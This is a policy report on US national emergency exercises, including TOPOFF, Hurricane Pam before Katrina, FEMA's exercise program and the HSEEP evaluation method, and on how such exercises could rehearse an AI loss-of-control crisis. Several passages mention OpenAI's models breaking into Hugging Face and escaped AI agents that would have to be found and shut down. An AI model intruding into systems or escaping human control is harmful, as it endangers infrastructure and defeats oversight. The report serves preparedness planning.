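In 2005 the governors of both host states and the secretaries of the same two cabinet departments took part. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that their participation was "not continuous," though top officials were involved in key decisions throughout. This may be realistic, since a president or governor would not spend five days on one problem in a real crisis. But it means that a list of participants can't show whether officials faced the hardest choices or only joined a briefing.

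Senior officials also created problems during the exercises. In 2005 they pressed their policy advisory group for the latest news, which was another office's job to provide. In 2007 federal leaders met so often that their staffs struggled to prepare the updates they wanted, and nobody formally passed on their decisions. An AI exercise that used stand-ins for senior decision-makers could easily miss such problems.

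### The same findings again

Several problems recurred across the exercises. The organizers of TOPOFF 2 quoted a complaint from the 2000 report about too many command posts, liaisons and response teams, and added that there may have been even more in 2003. In both 2003 and 2007, officials had trouble using predictions of where radiation would spread.

The color-coded national threat level is the clearest example. In the 2003 exercise, the government raised it to red, the highest level, for the first time, and agencies were unsure what they or anyone else should do. They were unsure again in the 2005 exercise. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security again found the levels unclear and noted that "similar issues were observed in previous TOPOFFs."

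Another problem was legal. In 2003, Illinois asked for a major disaster declaration after the simulated plague attack, to get as much federal help as possible. But the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-aid law, did not mention biological disasters, and FEMA read it as excluding them, so Illinois received a more limited emergency declaration. Neither the law nor FEMA's interpretation had changed by 2005, when players were still confused about which federal resources they could get.

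Some repetition is to be expected because each exercise used different cities, so a fire chief in Portland might make a mistake that one in Seattle had already made. But the change of cities doesn't explain the repeated problems with the threat levels and the Stafford Act, which were national and which federal officials had already seen.

The office that ran the exercises could not fix these problems itself. It could write a more realistic scenario, but it could not amend a law or tell other parts of the government what a red alert meant. The Inspector General accepted this but still wanted the office to work with those who had the authority and to track each problem until someone resolved it.

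### What the build-up cost, and what it bought

Planning for TOPOFF 3 began about 70 days after TOPOFF 2 ended and took most of two years. Eight states and one territory applied to host it. Five working groups then prepared the scenario, the intelligence reports, the evaluation, the public information and the role of private companies. Preparations also included seminars, a cyber exercise, a command post exercise and three large planning conferences. Even so, some organizations did not settle their roles until a few months before the exercise began.

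The organizing office spent $21.5 million, including about $13.1 million on the full-scale exercise itself and $2.5 million on a mock television network that broadcast news of the attacks to the players. Connecticut spent about $1 million in federal grants and staff time worth another $1 million. New Jersey's grants and salaries came to almost $1.9 million, and FEMA estimated its own costs at $500,000. These costs total nearly $26 million, excluding those of most other federal agencies, which the organizers did not collect.

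Without TOPOFF, Connecticut would have spent its grant money on its own exercises. It is hard to say whether TOPOFF was worth more than those, but a state exercise could not have tested how Connecticut worked with cabinet departments or the British government.

The government also depended heavily on a contractor that had worked on the series since TOPOFF 2. The Inspector General found that the office's staff could not keep the series going without substantial contractor support, and that the office would lose valuable knowledge if the contractor left. A standing program needs an owner that retains knowledge from past exercises, but the contractor held much of that knowledge for TOPOFF.

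Defenders of TOPOFF argue that much of the benefit came from the preparation. Participants at all levels told the organizers of TOPOFF 2 that the building-block approach had helped their planning enormously. Before TOPOFF 3, intelligence agencies found counterparts they had not known about and mapped the national intelligence system for the first time. During the exercise, both host states tested a private-sector liaison in their emergency operations centers. By 2007, a new center in Arizona was passing federal intelligence to state and local officials, and the federal center that modeled the spread of radiation was using revised procedures.

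These changes are real, and a count of repeated failures would not include them. But most of the evidence comes from participants and the agencies that ran the exercises, and some of the changes might have happened anyway after September 11. The stronger claim that TOPOFF 3 helped Britain respond to the London bombings of July 2005 would need evidence from the response itself.

A shorter build-up would have meant fewer seminars and fewer new contacts, but a long one has an additional drawback for AI, because the scenario can go out of date before the exercise. The TOPOFF 3 planners drafted their scenario by June 2004 for an exercise the following April, and the threats they chose, plague and mustard gas, did not change in the meantime. Planners who drafted an AI scenario ten months before a December 2026 exercise would have finished it before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

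## Why did the Hurricane Pam exercise not prevent the failures in Katrina?

In July 2004, about 300 emergency officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for Hurricane Pam, a simulated storm that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands along the Gulf Coast went without basic necessities for almost a week, according to *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate's report on the disaster. Few exercises offer such direct evidence of what rehearsal can achieve, because the disasters they simulate rarely happen so soon afterward. Pam improved parts of the response, but its organizers had largely left pre-storm evacuation out of the exercise, and the plans that participants wrote were still unfinished when Katrina arrived.

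### An exercise to write a plan

Louisiana had wanted a plan for a catastrophic hurricane since 1998, when Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. The state asked FEMA for money in August 2000 and again a year later. FEMA hired a contractor to gather information but said in January 2002 that there would be no further funding. In November 2003, officials briefed a White House adviser, who was "astonished" that no plan existed, according to *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, the testimony of the state's former planning chief (Fontenot, 2006). FEMA found money in March 2004. The planners had to spend it by September 30 and wanted to finish the exercise before the height of the hurricane season in August.

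Emergency managers normally write a plan, train people to use it, and then test it in an exercise. FEMA and Louisiana had no time for that, so they decided to write the plan during the exercise. They wanted 14 days, but FEMA headquarters thought that would cost too much and cut the exercise to eight, only five of which involved all the participants. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House Select Committee's report on Katrina, says FEMA paid a Baton Rouge company, Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), more than half a million dollars to design and run the exercise, and gave the company 53 days to prepare.

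Each morning, a National Weather Service representative described what the storm had done, and IEM described the damage. Participants then split into groups. Six spent the week on subjects such as search and rescue, shelter and medical care, and three took up a new problem each day. Every group had a facilitator and a note-taker, and the six week-long groups had to write part of the plan each day. Two weeks after the exercise, IEM delivered a 120-page draft.

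Using an exercise to write a plan might suit AI emergencies, for which there are few plans to test. Fontenot liked that the people writing the plan would also have to carry it out, since planners working alone often produce something unusable. But an exercise that produces a plan doesn't test it. Pam had no formal evaluation, and Fontenot would have counted a plan that was 70 percent complete as a success. Somebody still had to finish the plan, train people to use it, and hold another exercise to find its mistakes.

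### The simulated storm and the real one

In the exercise, Pam was a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane (on a five-category scale) that brought 20 inches of rain. Water poured over the tops of the levees and flooded New Orleans. IEM estimated the consequences for 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and checked some of the numbers with parish officials so that participants would not spend the week disputing them. The comparisons below come from *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), the testimony of IEM's chief executive, and use the Katrina figures available in January 2006.

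| | Hurricane Pam | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | Water flowed over them | Some also broke |
| People who left the area before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People displaced | 1.1 million | About 1 million |
| Hospitals | 15% affected across 13 parishes | All medical facilities in New Orleans affected |
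| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Deaths | 61,290 | About 1,100 in Louisiana, with more than 3,000 people missing |

The predictions about flooding, shelters and displacement were very close, but Beriwal was judging her own company's work, and some matches depend on which figures one uses. She compared 233,986 collapsed buildings in Pam with 250,000 destroyed homes in Katrina, but FEMA's press release *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) had put the simulated losses at 500,000 to 600,000 buildings.

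The predicted death toll was the largest error. IEM had assumed that about 1.2 million of the 1.9 million people in the area would stay, so its prediction meant that about 5 percent of those who stayed would die. At that rate, roughly 10,000 to 19,000 of the much smaller number who stayed for Katrina would have died. The successful evacuation therefore explains much of the error, but not all. The storm's path probably explains some of the rest, since Katrina passed about 15 miles east of the city, while the most damaging part of Pam went directly over it.

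The levee error mattered less for rescue planning, because either kind of failure floods the city. But a real levee breach is harder to notice than a flood announced in a briefing. The levee boards had no warning system, and the House Select Committee found that damaged communications and sporadic reports made it difficult to confirm the breaches. President George W. Bush said shortly afterward, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees." According to Fox News' *Docs Show Government Forewarned About Katrina Damage*, he later explained that he meant people's false relief when the levees seemed to have held. Pam's participants got no practice at finding out how bad things were, because the organizers told them each morning. RAND's Robot Insurgency has the same weakness.

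Officials also knew that many people had no way to leave. A 2002 FEMA study had found that about 100,000 people in metropolitan New Orleans lacked transportation. During Katrina, more than 70,000 people remained in the city, many of them without cars, and officials opened the Superdome stadium as a shelter of last resort.

Pam's organizers dropped pre-landfall evacuation and five other subjects when FEMA found their proposal too expensive. They sensibly cut evacuation because the state already had a plan for it, while almost nobody had planned for the aftermath. Beriwal told senators that every hurricane exercise in the region for 20 to 25 years had focused only on evacuation. Those exercises had not produced a working plan for people without cars, which suggests that putting evacuation back into Pam might not have solved the problem.

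### The buses

The organizers expected to hold follow-up sessions but struggled to pay for them. According to *Hurricane Pam*, the Senate report's chapter on the exercise, they postponed a session scheduled for September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Fontenot explained that federal budget rules barred FEMA from using the project's funds for federal employees' travel. FEMA officials also blamed "DHS taxes," apparently money that the Department of Homeland Security took from FEMA's budget. The government had money for exercises but was spending much more of it on terrorism. The department was then preparing TOPOFF 3, which was far more expensive than Hurricane Pam.

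About 100 officials finally met in late November to work on shelter, housing and medical care. Louisiana had also proposed a second large exercise to cover transportation, communications, security and other neglected subjects, but dropped it for lack of money. Officials did not take up transportation until a workshop in late July 2005.

Participants at that workshop set a target of 600 buses and 1,200 drivers, ready 50 hours before landfall. That may have been far too few, because a FEMA transportation official estimated that it would take 5,000 buses a day to move 75,000 people. The city's emergency chief said New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and had not finished negotiating with other transportation companies. Participants judged that the planning for transportation was less than 10 percent done. IEM rushed a draft transportation plan to FEMA on August 27, two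 days before Katrina struck, but no level of government had arranged the buses.

At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), witnesses from FEMA, the state and IEM described the same order of responsibility for arranging the buses. Local governments would provide what they could, the state would fill the gap, and the federal government would help if the state asked. Wayne Fairley of FEMA said the agency would have subtracted the local and state buses from the 600 and tried to supply the rest.

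But nobody seems to have settled how many buses each government would bring. Fontenot also doubted that FEMA could legally have handed over buses 50 hours before landfall, because no disaster would have been declared yet. Everyone could therefore agree on who was responsible without committing any agency to deliver a set number of buses by a set time.

Other tasks stalled similarly. Scott Wells, a FEMA official, told House investigators that Louisiana was supposed to write more detailed plans in six areas, including search and rescue, shelter and debris removal, but had made progress only on medical evacuation. Fontenot had focused his staff on rewriting the state's general emergency plan to match the new National Response Plan. He meant to bring agencies together afterward to fix the gaps in the Pam drafts, but left for a job at IEM in May 2005. He did not know what happened to the work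 after that.

### Where Pam helped

Pam's participants developed a "lily-pad" rescue method. Boat and helicopter crews would carry people to the nearest dry ground and go back for more, while others took the survivors to medical care or shelter. Rescuers used the method in Katrina and saved thousands of people. But there were not enough buses to take everyone onward, so survivors waited at some of the drop-off points for days without food or water.

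The exercise also helped medical workers, who opened two of the three temporary treatment centers that participants had planned, at Louisiana State University and Nicholls State University. The New Orleans airport served as a third. Participants had foreseen the need to evacuate hospitals and nursing homes surrounded by water, but they had not worked out how to do it.

The evidence that Pam helped is weaker for the evacuation by car, in which more than a million people left in about two days. Louisiana turned highways into one-way routes out of the city, and state transportation officials said Pam had greatly improved this plan. But the House Select Committee found that the state revised its evacuation plan after Hurricane Ivan caused huge traffic jams in 2004. Ivan probably contributed at least as much to the improvement, since Pam largely excluded evacuation. Beriwal herself gave weather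 forecasters and the news media most of the credit for the number of people who left, though she thought Pam's frightening projected death toll had also motivated officials.

FEMA staff consulted the drafts as Katrina approached. On August 27 they warned that the storm would exceed Pam's projections, and overnight on August 28 a manager found several tasks in the plan that federal agencies had not begun. The list was useful, but with landfall a day away, there was little time to act on it. Beriwal quoted a federal official's guess that responders used almost 75 percent of the plan to some degree. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence of how well those parts worked, because it would include the half-successful rescue method.

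### Would a finished plan have been enough?

More money in the last year would have helped, but probably would not have produced a finished and tested plan before Katrina. Beriwal estimated that the usual cycle of planning, training and exercising takes two and a half to four and a half years. If FEMA had agreed to Louisiana's first request in August 2000, the cycle would have ended by early 2005, even at its longest. A cycle that started in March 2004 would have run until at least September 2006. The years of delay before Pam probably did more harm than the missing $15,000, although the Senate investigators reasonably faulted Louisiana for not covering such small shortfalls itself.

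Officials also disagreed about what the plan meant, which more money would not have resolved. Some local officials treated it as a contract. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of Jefferson Parish, expected FEMA to deliver food, water and ice after 48 to 72 hours, but said that substantial help took 11 days. Beriwal described the plan as a guide that state and local officials had to turn into detailed plans. According to CBS News, the plan also allowed the federal government to send help before anyone requested it, but the FEMA and state witnesses at the Senate hearing still described a system based on requests.

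More senior participants might have exposed this disagreement. FEMA director Michael Brown, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part in Pam. Mark Wallace, who helped design the exercise, told Senate investigators that these officials could have reached binding agreements if they had taken part. According to the Sun Journal (2005), Brown followed the project from the beginning but was "almost sure" that its report never reached the White House.

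Some failures were in execution, and a better plan might not have prevented them. New Orleans did not order a mandatory evacuation until August 28, the day before landfall, and the House Select Committee concluded that an earlier order could have saved lives. It also found that Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, never invoked a well-known federal power for responding to catastrophes. The city had never ordered a mandatory evacuation before, so practice might have made the mayor quicker to act, but it could not have strengthened the levees, which the Army Corps of Engineers had not designed for the most severe hurricanes.

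The buses are the strongest argument for a funded program. Officials had identified the problem years earlier and estimated how many buses they needed. They still had to sign contracts, find drivers and hold another exercise to see whether the buses came. Pam's accurate predictions made the need obvious, but the exercise didn't provide the money for this work or make anyone responsible for it.

In 2006, Congress required FEMA to hold national exercises at least every two years. But a schedule alone would not have helped New Orleans. The government had already held three TOPOFF exercises before Katrina, all of them to practice responding to terrorist attacks.

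## Who decides what the US National Exercise Program rehearses?

A cabinet-level committee at the White House sets the priorities for the National Exercise Program, and FEMA turns them into exercises. Congress requires FEMA to hold a national exercise at fixed intervals but leaves the choice of emergency almost entirely open. So FEMA could hold an exercise on AI loss of control without a new law, if the White House wanted one.

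### The legal chain

In November 1988 President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12656, which set out how federal agencies should prepare for emergencies that threaten national security, above all a nuclear attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Assignment of Emergency Preparedness Responsibilities* (1988), created a "national security emergency exercise program" and made FEMA responsible for coordinating how the exercises are planned, run and evaluated. It applies to any "technological emergency" that seriously threatens national security, which would presumably include a severe loss of control over AI. But *National Level Exercises* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, points out that the order did not require exercises of national scope or broad participation by federal agencies.

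In 2003 President George W. Bush issued a directive, HSPD-8, in which he told the secretary of homeland security to write a multi-year exercise plan but did not say how often to hold exercises. Congress set a frequency in 2006, in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Training and exercises* section, FEMA must hold national exercises "not less than biennially." The exercises must test whether governments can prevent catastrophic terrorism, and whether they can respond to and recover from catastrophic incidents in general.

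The Act also covers exercise design. Exercises must be as realistic as practicable and stress the national preparedness system, and participants should get as little notice as is appropriate and safe. Where practicable, FEMA should simulate the partial or complete incapacitation of a state, local or tribal government. In 2019 Congress amended the Act so that the risk assessments behind the exercises must include "credible and emerging threats", not only credible ones. AI loss of control seems to fit that description well.

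President Barack Obama replaced HSPD-8 in 2011 with another directive, PPD-8, which made exercises part of a wider preparedness system that also covers planning, equipment and training. A president can rewrite such a directive at any time, but only Congress can remove the duty to hold a national exercise every two years.

### How a subject is chosen

The National Security Council's Principals Committee, which RAND's players represented in Robot Insurgency, identifies a short list of priorities for each cycle of the program. According to FEMA's *Principals' Exercise Priorities*, the committee draws on preparedness data, past exercises, real incidents, strategy documents and expert advice. FEMA's National Exercise Division then plans the national exercise around the list.

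The list for 2019 and 2020 had nine priorities, and FEMA (2018) published some of the evidence behind each. The list included cybersecurity partly because 87 percent of jurisdictions had named cyberattacks as a primary threat in their 2017 risk assessments. It included housing because only 20 percent of states and territories considered themselves proficient at it, and public health emergencies because pandemics were the second most commonly cited natural hazard in the assessments. That cycle began about a year before COVID-19, so the method can identify the right danger in time.

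It works less well for dangers local officials have never faced. Few county emergency managers are likely to include escaped AI agents in a risk assessment, so the idea would probably have to come from the Principals or from an incident such as the one at Hugging Face.

State and local governments also contribute by running their own exercises. They can ask FEMA for free help with design, scenarios and evaluation, and their findings go into the data that inform later priorities. FEMA's *NED News* (2023) reported that the agency supported 78 such exercises in 2022, including 40 that were part of that year's national exercise. In the fall of 2022, FEMA received a record 37 requests for help and accepted 24.

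The priorities only loosely influence what state and local governments practice. FEMA encourages them to follow the list but does not require it. According to FEMA's *National Exercise Program Overview of the 2021–2022 Cycle*, only 5 percent of state and local exercises in the agency's 2019 data matched the priority on continuity, which means keeping essential services going when a disaster hits the organizations that provide them. Only 4 percent of exercises in the 2019–2020 cycle matched the priority on economic recovery. A priority on AI might be just as easy to ignore. A ready-made scenario could help, and the 2006 Act already requires FEMA to offer model exercises that these governments can adapt.

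Participants also shape the national exercise once it has a subject. For the 2011 exercise, about an earthquake in the central United States, the states supplied six of the eight main objectives, the Department of Health and Human Services supplied one, and the head of FEMA chose the last. The homeland security secretary then added four more for senior leaders.

Agencies could also decide how much to take part. More than 4,000 federal employees from 43 agencies participated in 2011, but two agencies neither participated nor simulated their activities, although the program's rules required them to do one or the other. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *National Level Exercise 2011* (2011) found that no rule set how much an agency had to do, so the effort varied greatly. FEMA officials promised stronger accountability from 2013. AI companies could skip an exercise even more easily than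 federal agencies did, because the 2006 Act is about testing governments and does not require private companies to attend.

### Four-year cycle, two-year duty

FEMA held a national exercise every year from 2009 to 2012, then moved to a two-year cycle in 2013. In January 2023 it began a four-year cycle. FEMA did not explain the change in the newsletter that announced it. Each four-year cycle includes two national exercises, according to FEMA's *National Level Exercise* page, so the program still meets the legal minimum, but the Principals now set priorities every four years instead of every two.

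The six priorities for 2023 to 2026 are:

- adapting to climate change
- coordinating the response to complex incidents
- defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks
- handling public health emergencies
- keeping supply chains working
- recovering faster after disasters

Keeping the same list for four years gives a state time to find a weakness, work on it and test it again, but it is a drawback for a subject that changes as fast as AI. FEMA had a draft of this list by January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and none of the six priorities mentions AI. The second and third are still broad enough to cover an AI emergency. "Complex incident coordination" includes incidents that might not qualify for a disaster declaration under the Stafford Act, and whether an incident qualified confused players in two TOPOFF exercises.

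A four-year list can also outlast the administration that wrote it. The current one began under President Joe Biden and expires at the end of 2026, under President Donald Trump. The next list is therefore the obvious place to add AI.

Even then, an exercise would be years away, because FEMA starts planning each national exercise at least two years ahead and discusses ideas for it up to four years ahead, so that governments and companies can budget for it. If officials had proposed an AI scenario on the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, the exercise would normally have taken place in July 2028 at the earliest. This long lead time also fits poorly with the Act's preference for little notice, though planners can announce an exercise years ahead and still keep its details secret.

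FEMA also aims to alternate between adversaries and natural disasters, so the 2028 exercise would feature a natural disaster. AI loss of control doesn't clearly belong in either category, but the program's history suggests that the rotation is flexible.

### The national exercises since 2009

The exercises were called National Level Exercises (NLEs) until 2012, then Capstone Exercises, then NLEs again from 2018. The table combines accounts from the Congressional Research Service, the Inspector General, FEMA, and CNN's *National Exercise Program Fast Facts*.

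| Year | Scenario | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Terrorists try to enter the United States after an attack abroad | Covered prevention only |
| 2010 | Terrorists use an improvised nuclear device | Lasted two days |
| 2011 | Earthquake in the central United States | Real tornadoes and floods kept four states from playing |
| 2012 | Cyberattacks with physical effects | Ran from March to June |
| 2014 | Earthquake and tsunami | Marked 50 years since Alaska's 1964 earthquake |
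| 2016 | Threats from abroad that require a response at home | Five separate exercises |
| 2018 | Hurricane on the Mid-Atlantic coast | More than 90 federal departments and agencies |
| 2020 | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | FEMA cancelled most of it because of COVID-19 |
| 2022 | Earthquake, tsunami and oil spill in the Pacific Northwest | 55 discussion-based events |
| 2024 | Hurricane in Hawaii, with cyberattacks in Guam | First NLE with a climate objective |

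The Principals' list influenced FEMA's *National Level Exercise 2024*, which had "Climate Change Implications for National Security" as one of its four objectives. But that exercise also broke the rotation, because it was the second in a row to center on a natural disaster. Most of the 2020 exercise was cancelled, so the country went from 2012 to 2026 without completing a national exercise centered on cyberattacks.

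FEMA's regional cybersecurity workshops before the 2020 exercise had shown why a cyber exercise was needed. Of the respondents, 63 percent came from communities with no plan for a cyber incident, and almost half came from organizations that had never held a cyber exercise.

The program also had trouble carrying out large exercises in real time. In 2022 FEMA replaced the usual full-scale or functional exercise with 55 webinars, workshops, tabletop exercises and similar events spread over the year. FEMA's *National Level Exercise 2022 After-Action Report Executive Summary* (2023) attributes the change to the strain of the pandemic and of wildfires in the Pacific Northwest. The change was reasonable for tired staff, and the events may have reached people whom one big exercise would have missed, but discussions can't show whether a plan works under pressure. The Act requires national exercises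 every two years without specifying their form, so FEMA can keep to the schedule without rehearsing anything in real time.

The White House can also intervene late. In 2014 it cancelled Eagle Horizon, one of the exercises in that year's Capstone, without disclosing why.

Real disasters disrupted the exercises of 2011, 2020 and 2022. A real emergency would probably disrupt an AI exercise too, especially if the cybersecurity staff taking part had to respond to it. A program of several smaller exercises a year would lose less to any one emergency than a program built around a single large event.

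### NLE 2026

The current national exercise began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organization facilitates cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and the players coordinate the response to the consequences. The players include Colorado, the FEMA regional office that covers it and five other states, federal agencies, and private partners such as the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned power companies. FEMA wants to test how well the federal government coordinates, tracks events and manages resources during a cyber incident, and how officials share information and address the public. FEMA says the exercise supports presidential memorandums and the administration's priorities.

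This is probably the closest the national program has come to an AI emergency. If AI agents attacked the grid, Colorado would need much the same help from power companies and federal agencies as after a terrorist attack. Robot Insurgency opened with this kind of damage.

However, responding to a loss of control involves more than managing the consequences. Somebody also has to work out that an AI system is responsible, find every copy and shut it down, and much of that work would fall to AI companies and data center owners. The Congressional Research Service mentions no AI company among the participants, although it gives only examples. FEMA starts planning so early that it had probably settled the outline before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

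Since the exercise has months left to run, FEMA could still add an inject in which investigators begin to suspect an escaped AI agent. That would test, with little extra effort, whether officials in Denver and Washington know whom to call.

### Unpublished results and overlapping exercises

Most results of national exercises are not public. The Congressional Research Service says that none are, but FEMA has released a summary for 2022 and a set of slides, *National Level Exercise 2018 After-Action Findings* (2018), with 30 findings from the hurricane exercise. Some of the findings are specific enough to be useful. For example, two FEMA regions tried to get ambulances from the same contract, and most organizations failed to show that they could use their backup communications. Power companies and other private partners had no consistent role in federal and state operations centers.

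That last finding matters for NLE 2026, which again depends on cooperation with power companies. But the slides do not show who was supposed to fix the problem, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone did. FEMA could publish a list of findings with the responsible agency and current status of each, leaving out any that could help an attacker.

Another weakness is that several agencies run large exercises separately. The Department of Energy and the Department of Health and Human Services both hold national exercises with states and companies. Neither department has to coordinate its exercises with FEMA's, and nobody has to combine the findings.

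The overlap is closest in cybersecurity. Congress created a separate National Cyber Exercise Program at CISA, which is in the same department as FEMA. The law left FEMA's authority unchanged, according to PolicyRisk's copy, *Title 6, §665h*. CISA also runs Cyber Storm every two years. HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* calls it the country's largest cybersecurity exercise. The tenth edition was in 2026, the same year as FEMA's own cyber scenario.

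Some of this duplication is useful, because a network defender and a shelter manager need different practice. But each agency may rehearse its own part and assume that another will handle the rest, as happened with the buses in New Orleans. An AI emergency could easily involve CISA, FEMA and the Department of Energy at once. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider requiring agencies to coordinate their national exercises, track the results together and report on them.

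### FEMA in 2026

FEMA owns the program. In February 2026, around the time of a lapse in federal funding, it suspended all the work of its training and education division that did not directly support the soccer World Cup (FEMA, 2026). The suspension came two months before a national exercise on cyberattacks was due to start, and it covered the National Cybersecurity Preparedness Consortium, which FEMA funds to train local officials.

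A different division runs the exercises, and NLE 2026 began in April anyway. The 2006 Act may have helped, because it requires FEMA to run a training program and an exercise program but sets a minimum frequency only for national exercises, which makes training easier to put off. Losing the training still weakens the exercises, because people need to be taught whatever an exercise shows they don't know.

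A larger change may follow. On May 7, a council that President Trump had appointed to review FEMA approved its final report. Its recommendations focus on having state, local, tribal and territorial governments take control of managing their own disasters (FEMA, 2026). They also include new criteria for federal disaster aid, according to *Notes from the Director* (2026) from Colorado's Department of Local Affairs.

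These are recommendations to the president, and they leave the two-year duty in place. If the government adopts them, states will need more practice at leading a response, and so more of the free exercise support that FEMA now offers, but a smaller federal role might mean that FEMA offers less. State leadership also suits a flood or a wildfire better than a spreading AI agent, since no governor can shut down a data center in another state or negotiate with the Chinese government.

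## How does HSEEP turn an exercise into corrections?

FEMA's national exercises, and many that states, counties and hospitals run, follow the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). When players miss a target, evaluators work out why and propose a correction for the cause. The method is good at producing corrections, but there is much less evidence that anyone completes them.

The 2020 edition of HSEEP still appears to be current, but FEMA reviews the method every six years, so a revision may come soon. Organizers can adapt the method to their needs. Federal grants give many of them a reason to hold exercises. For example, Los Angeles County's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* covers a hospital exercise that a federal preparedness grant requires every year.

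### From priorities to a script

According to FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), planning starts well before any particular exercise. An organization's leaders hold a workshop with the people who would respond alongside them to review the threats they face, the findings of past exercises and real emergencies, and any requirements that come with grants or accreditation. They then choose priorities and write the Integrated Preparedness Plan, a multi-year schedule that covers training and equipment as well as exercises. If the last exercise showed that nobody could work the backup radios, the plan should put radio training before the next one, so that players don't run into the same problem again.

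For each exercise, a planning team writes objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In FEMA's sample objective, the staff of a fictional Central City have 15 minutes to send a public alert after they first hear of a hazardous spill. The county in the chlorine example took 41 minutes, so it would have missed this target. An AI company could write objectives in the same form. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing an activity after a serious alarm is close to this form, but a planner would have to specify the alarm, the staff and the activity.

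The team settles the objectives before it chooses a scenario. A hurricane and a cyberattack could both force a hospital to evacuate, so either might work for testing an evacuation. Planners who start with an exciting scenario may not learn what they most need to know.

The planners then write the master scenario events list, which is the script for an exercise that runs in real time. Each entry gives a time, a sender, a recipient, a message, the response the planners expect, and the objective it tests. Controllers also hold "contingency injects" in reserve in case players miss an important step. If nobody at the hospital asks for ambulances, a controller posing as a dispatcher might phone to ask whether it needs any.

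Planners know the script, so they normally don't play. During the exercise, one adviser keeps the facts of the scenario consistent. If players act sooner than scripted, controllers record the time and let them carry on. As soon as the exercise ends, players hold a meeting called a hotwash to discuss what went well and badly. Controllers and evaluators compare notes in a separate meeting.

### Rehearsing the same capability three times

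FEMA recommends a progressive approach, in which an organization rehearses the same capability in increasingly complex exercises. A region that wanted to get better at evacuating hospitals might start with a tabletop exercise, where managers talk through who finds beds and who sends ambulances. Once they had agreed, they could hold a functional exercise, where real staff make calls under time pressure to people playing the other hospitals. The last step would be a full-scale exercise, where crews move volunteers by ambulance.

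The order saves money, because discovering a disagreement about who finds the beds costs much less in a meeting room than with 30 ambulances waiting outside. But the order is flexible, so a region that did badly in the functional exercise might go back to a short drill on the part that failed.

The main drawback is that an organization can stop at the discussion stage, which is inexpensive. FEMA's 2022 national exercise stopped there, as have nearly all AI crisis exercises, and few organizers of the AI exercises have announced a harder follow-up.

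### A worked example: beds for 60 patients

Evaluators record their observations on a form called an exercise evaluation guide. It lists each objective and the critical tasks that players must complete to meet it, with space for notes and a rating. The guide should also include a capability target, which sets out what players must do, on what scale and how fast.

The New York State Department of Health's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2015) comes from Coastal Tempest, a functional exercise in Brooklyn. A simulated Category 3 hurricane was threatening New York City and Long Island, and the staff of an evacuation center had to find beds and transportation for patients. The guide has seven objectives, each with three to eight tasks. In one task, if their team leader told them to, staff had to check with any hospital or nursing home that had not confirmed a transfer after four hours.

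Everything in this example is invented except the four-hour rule. A hospital has to move 60 patients before a hurricane arrives, and at 9:00 it asks a regional center to find beds for them. The center has confirmed 46 beds by 1:00 and confirms the last one at 2:20.

The evaluators first reconstruct what happened and then ask why. Two hospitals had provisionally accepted the other 14 patients but never called back to confirm. The center's staff did not follow up because the manual required them to wait four hours and then get the team leader's permission before doing so.

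| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find and confirm beds for all of an evacuating hospital's patients within four hours of its request |
| Critical task | Confirm each transfer with both hospitals |
| Target | 60 patients in 4 hours |
| Observed | 46 patients in 4 hours, and all 60 in 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Rating | Unable to be performed |
| Root cause | The manual makes staff wait four hours, and get permission, before chasing a hospital |
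| Corrective action | Cut the wait to one hour, drop the need for permission, and brief every shift |
| Owner | The center's operations chief |
| Due date | June 1, seven weeks after the exercise |
| Retest | A drill on June 15 in which one hospital fails to call back, then the full target at the next functional exercise |

Finding the root cause matters most here, because an evaluator who stopped at "staff were slow to follow up" would probably recommend more training, which would teach staff to follow a bad rule more carefully. The retest also has to include a hospital that doesn't call back, or the center could pass without using the new rule.

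Some corrections take longer than revising a manual. If a hospital can't afford a change before its next exercise, the California Hospital Association's *Hospital Disaster Preparedness* recommends adopting an interim measure and testing that.

FEMA's own sample correction is weaker than this one. In it, several organizations in Central City are confused about who does what after a hazardous spill, so the city will hold a seminar. The sample gives a date for finishing the seminar's planning and, oddly, a later date for deciding whom to invite. It gives no date for the seminar itself, so officials could meet both deadlines without holding it. It also doesn't include a test of whether the confusion has gone.

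The template that organizations fill in, FEMA's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), has a similar gap. It has columns for the responsible organization, a contact person, a start date and a completion date, but none for a retest. FEMA tells organizations to have a system for validating completed corrections, but leaves the design to them.

### How much do the ratings mean?

The template defines four ratings:

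- **Performed without challenges.** Players met the objective, followed the relevant plans and laws, created no extra safety risks and did not disrupt other activities.
- **Performed with some challenges.** The same, except that evaluators saw ways to do it better.
- **Performed with major challenges.** Players met the objective but disrupted other activities, added to health or safety risks, or departed from plans or laws.
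- **Unable to be performed.** Players did not meet the objective.

Three of the four ratings therefore mean players met the objective. A report could contain no "unable" ratings and still describe a response that put patients at risk.

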